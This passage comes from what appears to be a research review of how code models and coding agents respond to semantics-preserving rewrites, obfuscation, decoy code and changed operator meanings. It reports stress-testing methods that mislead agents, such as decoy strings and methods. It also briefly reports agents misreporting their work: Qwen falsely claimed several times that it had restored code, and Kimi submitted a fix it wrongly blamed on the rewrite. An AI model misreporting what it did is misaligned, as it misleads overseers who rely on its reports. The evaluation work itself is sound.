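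The researchers tested only these three models on the rewritten programs because of cost. They tested reasoning models only on the original programs, where o3-mini succeeded on 8.6% at low effort and 10.6% at high effort, about the same as the others. It is still unknown, then, whether reasoning makes specifications less sensitive to rewrites.

### Revising code after a review

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's code and comments on what should change. *Consistent or Sensitive?* tested five tools that automatically revise code in response to such comments. Two are older models trained for this task, T5-small and a version of LLaMA 7B. The other three, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, are general-purpose models. None of the five has reasoning training, and all date from before 2025.

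The data consist of 2,032 Java methods with real review comments and the revisions that developers made. The researchers applied nine kinds of rewrite to the methods, one at a time, and made the same rewrite to the developer's revision so that a tool's output could still match it exactly. The tools produced up to 45.3% fewer correct revisions on the rewritten code.

All five tools had matched the developer's revision on 464 of the original methods, so they can be compared on the same code. A tool passes the strict test if its revision of the rewritten method matches the expected one exactly, and the lenient test if it makes all the required changes, even if it also makes others. The table shows the average loss over the nine rewrites.

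| Tool | Average loss, exact match | Average loss, required changes made |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 21% | 8% |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned | 24% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 16% |

On exact matches, Llama 3.3 70B was the most robust and the much smaller tuned LLaMA was the least. On the lenient test, the tuned LLaMA's score fell the least and that of DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, fell the most. These results don't show that larger models are either less or more sensitive, because the tools also differ in age and training.

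(The paper's tables disagree about the tuned LLaMA. One puts its largest loss on the shared methods at 24.5%, and another puts it at 45.2%. The averages here use the second table, which lists every rewrite.)

The strict test counts some reasonable behavior as failure. One rewrite inserts a variable that is always false, followed by a condition that depends on it. A tool fails if it makes the requested change but also deletes this pointless code. The researchers see the deletion as a sign that the tool is relying on memorized patterns, but a human reviewer might welcome it. The lenient test can also fail a tool that makes the right change differently from the developer.

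Swapping the branches of a condition did the most damage to the tuned LLaMA and GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing their exact matches by 45% and 41%. Randomly renaming variables reduced exact matches by 8% to 17% across the five tools. A rewrite inside the lines that the reviewer had commented on roughly halved the odds of an exact match compared with one entirely before them, and rewrites farther away did less harm. This fits the idea that models are most sensitive to changes in the code they have to revise. But location and the other measured features of the rewrites explained only 6% of the variation in results, so they are little help in predicting which revision will fail.

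This study did more to limit random variation than the two on faults and specifications. The researchers generated ten revisions of each original method and counted the method as solved if at least one revision was correct. They used the same setting for the rewritten methods. Some random variation remains, because a tool with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

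The researchers also asked the four models that accept prompts to explain step by step how the comment related to the code. On rewritten methods, this raised exact matches by an average of 3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 1 point for the tuned LLaMA, but lowered them by 4 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers conclude that such prompts tend to make the tools less consistent. However, they don't report the prompt's effect on the original methods, so it may have made DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at revising code in general, whether rewritten or not.

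## Harder rewrites and familiar-looking code with a changed meaning

One simple rewrite of a short function hardly affects the strongest reasoning models. Any remaining weakness should show up when testers stack several rewrites or use ones that are harder to undo. Few studies have tried this on frontier models. In one of them, Saghatchian and colleagues' stacking test, Qwen3 235B handled five edits almost perfectly when it wrote out its steps. Two 2026 studies of agents found much larger effects.

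### Stacked rewrites in hacking puzzles

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 Python puzzles from security contests. The solver has to recover hidden text, called a flag, for instance by reversing an encryption routine. They tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each configuration could run commands and its own Python scripts, and attempted each version of every puzzle five times.

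| Rewrite | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Inserted comments | 97.0% |
| Inserted conditions | 95.1% |
| Inserted functions | 94.3% |
| Inserted loops | 88.5% |
| All four insertions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four insertions | 55.7% |
| Automatic obfuscation | 28.4% |

Single rewrites had little effect on the success rate, but combining four insertions cut it by a third. These averages understate the effect, because three of the puzzles only require running a file, which works however the code is written. If the models always solved those three, they solved about 56% of the others after all four insertions.

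In the last row, the obfuscation tool encrypts the program's text strings and compresses the code. This is a different sort of test because a model can't read anything until it has written a script to unpack the code.

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of the rewrites is greater than the sum of their separate effects. This is true in percentage points, since the four separate drops add up to 17 and the combined drop is 34. It isn't true on the odds scale, because the separate rewrites reduce the odds of success by factors that multiply to about 72, while the combination reduces them by a factor of 28. Both comparisons are imperfect because the researchers limited the insertions of each kind when they combined the rewrites.

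In 97.9% of failures, the run reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% came from submitting three wrong flags. The researchers take this to mean that the rewrites make models work harder but don't usually cause errors in logic. The models did use almost twice as many tool calls after the combined rewrite. But an agent that misunderstood a puzzle might also run out of tokens, because it might never find anything that looks like a flag. Only runs with a larger limit could show how many of these puzzles the models would eventually solve.

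Setting reasoning to "high" made little difference compared with each model's default. However, Gemini 3 Pro already defaults to "high", so its two configurations may have been identical, which weakens the comparison. GPT-5.1, which can run with reasoning turned off, improved the most.

### Refactored projects

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* tests how agents handle edits that programmers make in ordinary work, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. The agent receives a C or C++ project with a known vulnerability and must produce an input that triggers it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original projects. Its success rate averaged 34.4% after one of three common edits, 26.7% after two and 20.0% after all three.

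The published rates for this model match whole numbers of successes in 60 runs, which would mean about 20 projects with three runs each. If so, the model succeeded in about nine fewer runs with three edits than with one. This suggests that further edits lower the success rate, but the first edit clearly caused most of the drop.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how hard a rewrite is. Renaming alone, with names that could confuse a reader, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 23.3%, almost as low as with the three edits combined. In the hacking puzzles, renaming lowered success by less than a point. An agent can read a short puzzle from start to finish, but in a large project it may rely on names to decide where to look.

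How the researchers chose projects probably exaggerates the drops. They kept only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved with more reasoning, so the original code may have been in a form that happened to suit the model. Almost any change would then tend to lower the success rate. A small experiment on four projects is consistent with this. Moving repeated code into shared functions lowered the success rate from 50% to 42%, and doing the reverse lowered it to 8%. Three other edits and their opposites also lowered it. With only 12 runs per condition, the individual figures are very uncertain.

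Reasoning helped much less on the rewritten projects. With a budget of $2 per task, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from none to high increased its success on the originals from 20% to 63%. On the rewritten projects, no effort setting got it above about 33%. Quadrupling the budget raised that maximum to a little over 40%. In a sample of 109 failed runs on rewritten projects, the agent ran out of budget in 20%. The rest, unlike most failures in the hacking puzzles, were wrong answers, where the agent stopped with an input that triggered no vulnerability.

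The researchers confirmed that each rewritten project passed its own tests and that a known input still triggered the vulnerability. They did not show that every other input that triggers it in the original also does so in the rewritten version. Some edits add safety checks, which could block other ways of triggering the same bug.

### Graded obfuscation

Studies that grade rewrites by strength have produced less regular results. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), accuracy generally fell as obfuscation became heavier, but seldom at every step. Several small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored highest on mildly obfuscated code rather than on the originals. Using a stored number to decide which block runs next lowered accuracy more than adding layers of function calls. A reader has to track that number throughout, so this may be another case of a rewrite making the program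 harder to trace.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) combined up to six kinds of obfuscation and asked models to restore readable code. Reasoning gave little advantage when the obfuscation was mild, but when it was severe, DeepSeek-R1 preserved more of the program's meaning than models without reasoning training. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that in two model families, Qwen and Llama, obfuscation was more likely to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one for reasoning models than for non-reasoning models. This may be because reasoning models generally did better on the original code, and so started with more correct verdicts that obfuscation could change.

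Researchers often search for the most damaging rewrite when testing small encoders, but rarely when testing large models. *XOXO* (2025) describes one such search, which builds up a sequence of edits, such as renames, based on how much each lowers the model's confidence, so like ALERT it needs a confidence score.

### When one operator changes the answer

A model shouldn't become so indifferent to the wording of code that it misses a small edit that matters. Consider this function:

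```python
def larger(a, b):
    return a if a < b else b
```

The function uses `<`, so it returns the smaller of two numbers, and `larger(3, 5)` gives 3. Its name and layout suggest that it returns the larger one, which it would do with `>`. A model that recognizes the familiar function without checking the operator will answer 5.

The same reliance on familiar patterns can make a model look robust in an ordinary test. If a tester adds dead code to the usual version, with `>`, a model that recognizes the function will still answer 5, which is correct for this version. Conversely, a model may read every operator correctly but lose its place in a long rewritten program. Tests with a changed answer can therefore reveal reliance on familiar patterns, but they don't measure sensitivity to semantics-preserving transformations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' test with swapped built-in functions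 has the same limitation.

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) generated such edits automatically in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. They changed one operator, keyword or number in a program, and kept the result only if it ran without an error and returned a different output on the chosen input. If several edits qualified, they picked one that had the program run nearly the same lines as before, so that the edited version would be about as complex as the original.

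The model then had to predict the output. Yang and colleagues define reversion as giving the output of the other version of the program. The table shows reversion as the share of answers on edited programs that would have been right for the unedited ones. They left out programs that return true or false, because any mistake on those would count as a reversion.

The table covers a set of 112 common list functions written by GPT-4o, such as binary search, and a set of LeetCode solutions from after the models' training cutoffs.

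| Model | List functions: original | Edited | Reversion | LeetCode: original | Edited | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 85% | 32% | 56% | 22% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 92% | 37% | 54% | 35% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 94% | 59% | 30% | 51% | 51% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 97% | 70% | 22% | 68% | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100% | 73% | 26% | 76% | 69% | 13% |
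| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 68% | 29% | 75% | 68% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80% | 16% | 89% | 80% | 9% |
| *Reasoning* | | | | | | |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 96% | 3% | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% | 1% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On the list functions, reversion averaged 33% for the seven models without reasoning training and 1% for the three with it. The researchers prompted the seven to write out their steps too, so writing out steps doesn't fully explain the difference.

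Size mattered much less. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model predicted more of the edited functions correctly than the smallest, but its reversion rate was only slightly lower, and reversions made up nearly all of its remaining mistakes. QwQ, which has the same number of parameters as the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, almost never reverted.

To check whether the edits simply made programs harder, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 100 programs assembled at random from basic list operations. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 86% on the originals and 87% on the edited versions, with reversion below 1%. The edits lowered its score only when the original was familiar, and it did better on the edited random programs than on edited versions of ordinary functions.

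This doesn't show which part of the code was familiar. The edits don't change names, so a broken binary search is still called `binary_search`. A model that relies on the name will revert to the familiar version for much the same reason that a false comment might mislead it. Renaming the functions before editing them would help separate the effect of the name from that of the code itself.

In another experiment, the researchers showed models both versions of a program and asked for the output of whichever one they were more confident about. The reasoning models still favored familiar code, choosing the unedited list function at least 95% of the time, but they were right about almost all of the edited functions they did choose.

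### New meanings for familiar symbols

In PLSemanticsBench, Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of operators, so a model has to apply the new rules throughout a program, not just notice one edit. In another condition, they replaced the usual operators and keywords with symbols from a rare ancient script. The table shows the published accuracies on short, human-written programs, averaged over the two notations used for the rules.

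| Models | Usual symbols | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models without reasoning training, immediate answers | 28% | 5% | 12% |
| The same four, written steps | 72% | 3% | 43% |
| Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 5% | 56% |
| QwQ, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 67% | 92% |

Writing out steps greatly improved accuracy under the usual rules but didn't help at all after the meanings were swapped. A model that carefully traces a swapped program using the usual meanings will reliably reach the wrong answer. The distilled models did no better, which fits the small effect of distillation on sensitivity in Spiess and colleagues' tests.

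The last group lost more points from the swap than the models that answered immediately (32 versus 22), but it kept two-thirds of its correct answers, compared with less than a fifth for those models. Unfamiliar symbols also force a model to rely on the supplied rules, but they have no old meaning to override. The last group's four models lost only about 8 points with these symbols, so most of their loss after the swap probably came from conflict with the old meanings rather than difficulty in following rules.

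The models also differed widely. The swap barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5-mini scored 79% in both notations, but o3-mini scored 41% in one and 63% in the other.

Even Gemini became more sensitive to the swap as the programs got longer. Depending on the notation, the swap lowered its score by 1 to 3 points on human-written programs, which had a median of 19 lines, by 7 to 9 on translated programs of about 100 lines, and by 30 to 43 on the much longer machine-generated ones. The effect grew less steeply on the odds scale, where the factor rose from about 2.0 to 2.3 and then 3.5 in the one notation that allows the comparison. The 2.0 is based on only a few errors.

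Marinov and colleagues seem to contradict one of these results. In their simpler test, unfamiliar symbols hurt performance more than swapped operators did, with median drops of 32 and 19 points on human-written programs across all the models and both notations.

The task probably explains the reversal. Swapping the operators disguises only one of the test's five kinds of error, division by zero, so a model can ignore the swap and still get most answers right. The unfamiliar symbols disguise every kind, including a misplaced `break`, except the use of an undeclared variable. The result therefore doesn't show that overriding an old meaning is easier for models than learning a new symbol.

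The strongest model in that test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored lower with swapped operators than with unfamiliar symbols on human-written programs, as models did in PLSemanticsBench. On machine-generated programs, its score fell by 31 to 33 points when operators were swapped. Missing every division by zero would explain only about half of that drop, so the longer programs must have caused other mistakes.

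### Names as cues for remembered answers

*When Names Disappear* links this reliance on familiar code to ordinary renaming tests. The researchers gave models new inputs for programs from existing benchmarks and counted how often a model predicted the benchmark's output for the old input. These answers became much rarer, and often disappeared, when the researchers obscured the names. They conclude that names can cue a model to retrieve a memorized output.

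If so, renaming lowers accuracy on the benchmark's original input because it removes the cue for the remembered output. That output is usually wrong for a new input, so removing the cue there prevents some mistakes. Testing renamed programs on both old and new inputs could therefore help distinguish the loss of a remembered answer from difficulty following unfamiliar names.

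## Coding agents in rewritten repositories

A coding agent can run a rewritten function instead of tracing it, and if it misreads something, a failing test may reveal the mistake and let it try again. These abilities could make the agent less sensitive to superficial changes than its underlying model is on its own.

An agent first has to find the relevant code, usually by searching for words. The standard tool is `grep`, a command that lists every line containing a given piece of text. It works well on ordinary repositories. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex searched with grep and named every function that needed changing within its top five guesses for 83% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite. LocAgent, which follows a map of the code's structure, did so for 60%. Grep-based search tended to fail when several functions had similar names, or when the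 agent stopped at a line that calls a function without reaching the function itself.

Early search results also limit what an agent looks at later. According to *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), agents mentioned about 50 files per task and opened six or seven, mostly ones that had already appeared in their output. If false matches fill the first search, the agent may never open the right file.

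A tester can create false matches with decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing the words an agent is likely to search for. Suppose a bug report says that `apply_discount` sometimes shows the message "discount applied twice". A tester could add two decoys to an unrelated part of the project:

```python
class Report:
    def refresh(self):
        note = "discount applied twice"   # nothing reads this
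        self.reload()

    def apply_discount(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:                         # the body never runs
            value = 0
```

Neither addition affects the program, but a search for the function or the message now returns this class alongside the real code.

### Fourteen rewrites and a random sampler

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues measured how much such changes affect the repair of real bugs. They wrote 14 semantics-preserving transformations for Python:

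| Type | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Control flow | Swap branches; turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop; unroll one pass of a `while` loop; split "if A and B" into two nested conditions |
| Expressions | Mirror a comparison; reorder operands; add a double negation; split a text string in two |
| Names | Replace local variable names with synonyms |
| Inert code | Wrap a block in a condition that is always true; wrap a block in redundant error handling; add a block that never runs |
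| Decoys | Add an unused string taken from the bug report; add a dead method with a name taken from the report |

Such rewrites are harder to get right in a repository than in a short function. `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers but not for text, and Python code often doesn't state which type a variable holds. Some programs also inspect their own variables or methods, so even adding code that never runs can change what they do. The researchers skipped any place where they couldn't establish that a rewrite was safe. To check the rewrites, they applied each kind everywhere it fitted in three large projects and ran the projects' tests, almost 43,000 in total. Every test gave the same result as before. They didn't rerun the tests on each rewritten repository in the main experiment.

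A random sampler combined these transformations to produce rewritten copies, or variants, of each repository. For each variant, it picked three of the 14 transformations and drew a separate probability for each to determine how many files to apply it to. It always included the files that the correct fix has to change. Within a file, it rewrote 70% of the places where the transformation could be applied. A typical variant altered about 7% of the project's lines, not counting added ones.

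The sampler never used an agent's results to look for more damaging variants, so the study measures average sensitivity to random rewrites. A search like those used against small encoders could find variants that hurt performance more. Two of the 14 transformations are decoys, so about 40% of the variants would have included at least one decoy.

The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder collection. It tested four models, each with two scaffolds: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The mini-SWE agent scaffold gives the model a command line and one continuous history. OpenCode adds dedicated tools for searching and editing, and can hand parts of a job to subagents. In each of the 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the agent attempted every task 20 times in the original repository and once in each of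 20 variants, for 17,280 runs across the study.

### Why one run per variant is enough

Running an agent once on each variant gives the best estimate of the average drop for a fixed number of runs, even though results vary a lot between runs.

Let *p* be the agent's chance of solving the task in a particular variant. Across variants, *p* has mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Runs on the same variant can also succeed or fail by luck, which adds a second source of variance, *ν*, equal to the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across variants.

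If the tester runs the agent *K* times on one variant, the resulting success rate has a variance of *σ*² + *ν*/*K*. Averaging over *N* variants divides this by *N*. With a total budget of *R* = *NK* runs, the variance of the estimated mean is

Var = (*Kσ*² + *ν*) / *R*

Random variation between runs of the same variant adds *ν*/*R* to the variance, however the tester divides the runs. Differences between variants add more as *K* rises, because the same number of runs then covers fewer variants. The variance is therefore lowest when *K* is 1, with one run per variant.

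For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving half of all possible variants and a 50% chance of solving the rest. Then *μ* is 0.7, *σ*² is 0.04 and *ν* is 0.17. With 20 runs, the tester could choose among these designs:

| Variants | Runs per variant | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0185 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0485 | 22 points |

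When an agent runs only once on each variant, a tester can't tell whether a failure happened because the variant was unusually hard or because the agent was unlucky. This design therefore can't show worst-case sensitivity, such as whether the agent fails on a few variants every time.

### Small average drops that vary by configuration

Agents solved fewer tasks after the rewrites in 13 of the 16 configurations. The other three improved by less than a point each. In six configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero, whereas we would expect about one if the rewrites had no effect. The intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the method treats a task that an agent solved in all 20 runs as one it could never fail. They also apply only to these 54 tasks and don't estimate the effect on the full benchmarks.

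The drops were small. This table averages them over the four models, with the corresponding change in odds:

| Benchmark and scaffold | Solved in original form | Drop in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 | 1.14 |
| Verified, OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 | 1.13 |
| Pro, mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| Pro, OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 | 1.23 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler scaffold is consistently more robust. That holds on both benchmarks in percentage points, but the difference on Verified disappears on the odds scale.

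The order of the models, ranked by points lost, also changed between configurations. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5. With mini-SWE agent, Opus lost 1.8 points on Verified but 6.7 on Pro, the largest drop in the study. With OpenCode on Pro, it lost the least of the four models. The researchers call this a "jagged robustness frontier" and argue that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and project.

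Some of this unevenness is probably noise. If an agent had an 85% chance of solving each of 28 tasks, the standard error of its average drop would be 2.1 points, so a difference between two configurations would have to be about six points to be significant. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the error smaller. Even so, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence about which one is more robust. Qwen's gap of 5.3 points between scaffolds is better evidence of a real difference.

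Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. Its success rate fell by 35 to 50 points on each of them, and by about two points on average on the other 23. The 50-point drop was on a task from Element, a chat program written mainly in TypeScript. The transformations change only Python files, but the researchers accepted any Pro project with at least one suitable Python file. The code that Opus had to fix in Element was therefore probably unchanged, and chance or some difference in setup seems more likely than the rewrites to have caused the drop. Without this task, Opus's average drop would be about five points.

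Some results also improved sharply after the rewrites. MiniMax with OpenCode, for example, scored 55 points higher on one task from the project Seaborn. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold had an interval that excluded zero, which is no more than chance could produce. The study therefore provides evidence of a small average effect but doesn't show which tasks are sensitive.

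The choice of tasks may have affected Opus's results in particular, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus had solved in their original form. They measured the original success rates with new runs, so lucky successes during selection didn't inflate the drop. But the selection may still favor projects whose original code happened to suit Opus.

### The extra cost of rewritten code

The rewrites affected cost more widely. On Verified, successful repairs became more expensive in all eight configurations, by 4.0% for Opus with mini-SWE agent to 22.9% for MiniMax with OpenCode. On Pro, OpenCode's costs rose by 9% to 13%, and mini-SWE agent's barely changed. These figures exclude failed runs, which can be long and expensive. The results are similar when failed runs are included, with a maximum increase of 25.4%.

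The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9% on Verified, so most of the largest cost increases came from agents processing more text at each step. Part of this is unavoidable because inserted code makes files longer, and reading the extra lines adds to the cost even if they don't confuse the agent. As with the longer reasoning in output-prediction tests, a higher cost doesn't by itself show that a model misunderstood the code.

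Opus with mini-SWE agent responded differently on Verified, taking about 20% fewer steps after the rewrites but writing more than twice as much at each step. This happened on all 28 tasks. On Pro, the number of steps barely fell. Random rewrites would normally affect some tasks much more than others, so the uniform change on Verified could also come from an unnoticed difference between the two sets of runs, although the researchers report using identical settings.

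### Agents that noticed the rewrites

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely. They chose many of these for their unusual results, so the runs show how rewrites can affect an agent but not how often they do.

Decoys worked as intended in at least one case. Opus searched the code of Open Library, an online book catalog, for a keyword from the bug report, and unused strings containing that keyword misled it. In another case, a test failed because Kimi's fix was incorrect, but Kimi attributed the failure to a text string that the sampler had split in two and submitted the fix anyway.

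Other agents noticed that the code was odd. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its fix. Qwen did the same in the plotting library Matplotlib, but only after incorrectly reporting several times that it had already done so. Opus sometimes simplified the rewritten code as part of its fix, which adds work and increases the risk of breaking something.

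An agent that restores the original code is no longer working on the rewritten version, so its success makes the measured drop too small. Agents often did this in early trials with many decoys, so the researchers limited each decoy transformation to five keywords and, for each keyword, at most ten files beyond those the fix has to change. Restoring old code is a sensible response to a suspicious commit, but it wouldn't help in a project that had always been written in an unusual way.

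### Decoy files and hidden dependencies

Performance drops much more when a rewrite makes the whole project harder to navigate. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the SWE-bench Verified repositories in three ways. First, they routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, so a file no longer showed directly where its components came from. Second, they renamed the file that needed fixing, put a module with the old name in its place to pass requests along, and added fake files that closely resembled the real one. Third, they moved constants from the code into separate data files.

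All eight models used mini-SWE agent.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Drop in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 18.0 | 2.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 12.8 | 1.9 |
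| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 14.4 | 1.8 |

The average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. With 500 tasks per model, noise between runs can't explain drops of 12 points or more. Each of the three changes lowered success on its own, and combining them lowered it further.

These changes preserve what the program does, but they are hardly superficial, since a human programmer would also need longer to find the right file among several near-copies. On the original repositories, GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the tasks it solved. After the rewrites, the average number of files that agents opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li and colleagues found that agents often kept exploring instead of starting to edit, and that adding a separate first step to summarize the project's structure improved results. Agents seem to struggle at least partly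 because they have to organize information from many files, which tests on single functions can't measure.

### A study that found no clear loss

Drăgoi (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Drăgoi tested two commercial agents on bug reports and feature requests from two Java projects. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, attempted 25 tasks, and Codex, running GPT-5.1-codex, attempted 24 of them.

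Drăgoi applied three kinds of transformation cumulatively. The first changed about 900 class, method and variable names per task to names of similar meaning suggested by GPT-5 mini. The second changed control flow, using tools that De Koning and colleagues had built for their repair study. The third shuffled the order of methods within each class. Each agent attempted every version of every task ten times.

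| Change in average score, in points | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| New names | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| New names and control flow | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| New names, control flow and method order | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these changes was significant in a paired comparison. A separate rank-based test found that Claude Code performed better with all three transformations than with none. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code made the agent explore more. But most of the gain came from having fewer runs in which the agent's code failed to compile and so scored zero. There were about ten such runs on the original projects and four to seven on each rewritten version. Among runs that compiled, every average was within 0.3 points of the original.

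Repeated runs on the same task had an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex, which is more than any change in the table. Drăgoi therefore says the study can't prove there is no effect. But an average over about 250 runs varies much less than a single run, so this comparison understates the evidence. He also checked whether each task's score stayed within 2.5 points of the original. With all the transformations tested, this held for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and the rest were inconclusive.

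The scoring is a bigger limitation. Each run's score is the share of the task's tests that pass, and most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, many of which already passed before the agent changed anything. If only 4 of 200 tests check the requested change, an agent that fails completely but breaks nothing else still scores 98, which is within the 2.5-point margin of a perfect repair. The thesis is therefore good evidence that the rewrites didn't cause more broken builds, but weaker evidence that agents made the requested changes equally often.

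Average costs stayed within 7% of the original. With all three transformations, both agents searched and read about 15% more, but only one of these increases was statistically significant, and that one is based on 13 tasks. Costs are especially hard to compare because runs vary widely. On one fully rewritten task, Codex used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens to reach the same score.

Drăgoi attributes the agents' robustness to the feedback loop and contrasts it with the drops of up to 70 points that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported for models without tools. Those drops probably result largely from how the researchers counted programs to which a rewrite didn't apply, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. To isolate the loop's effect, a tester would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without tools.

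### Whether agents remember the original repositories

An agent may do better on the original code because it has seen the project, or even the fix, in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, partly because some tests check for details that the bug report doesn't mention.

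As in tests on short programs, contamination can inflate the drop if new names stop the model from recalling a fix. It can also hide part of the drop if the model can still recall the fix after the rewrite. If an agent remembers the fixes for a share *m* of the tasks and can apply them whatever the code looks like, the measured drop is only (1 − *m*) times the drop on the tasks it has to work out. Contamination may have hidden part of the drop in *A Jagged Frontier*, which kept the bug reports and the names of files, classes and functions.

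In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues renamed a project's files, classes, functions and module-level variables but kept the names of outside libraries. They also tested three milder changes: rewording the bug report, reordering the definitions in the files that need fixing, and rewriting the code around the fix. All the models used mini-SWE agent. The table shows the drops in SWE-bench Verified scores, in points.

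| Model | Original success | Reworded report | New names | Reordered files | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 0.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | | | | | 14.4 |

Renaming lowered scores the most. Reordering and rewriting code lowered them by one to three points, similar to the average drops in *A Jagged Frontier*, so renaming accounts for most of the difference between the two studies' results.

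In one repair of the web framework Django, the agent searched for a phrase from the bug report and quickly found the right file under `django/db/models`. In a version of the project with changed names, that file was under `storage_engine/object_models`, and the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same fix. For the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, more than 80% of the extra work on rewritten projects was exploration rather than editing or testing.

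Chen and colleagues believe the agents were relying on memory. Before the main experiment, experts revealed each bug report to the models piece by piece, without showing them the project. Every model showed clear signs of leaked information on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

But the new names also carried less meaning. Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database results, could become `LedgerSuite`. A programmer who had never seen Django would also find the second name less helpful. Drăgoi's replacements kept roughly the original meaning, and he found no clear drop in performance. This suggests that lost meaning is part of the explanation, although the two studies used different tasks, agents and scores.

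To separate the effects of memory and difficulty, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them both before and after all four changes. This suggests that the changes don't make tasks much harder when the model can't remember the fix. However, with so few tasks solved, noise could hide a real drop. If the changes had lowered the odds of success by the same factor as on Verified, the model would have solved about 13 tasks instead of 19. A more capable agent would provide a stronger test.

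GPT-5.1 may have done little reasoning in this test. It can run with reasoning turned off, and with default settings it solved 44.6% of the original tasks, while the older GPT-5 solved 65.0% on the same benchmark with the same scaffold in Li and colleagues' study. If GPT-5.1 did little reasoning, its drop doesn't show how sensitive it would be with reasoning turned on.

### The newest models

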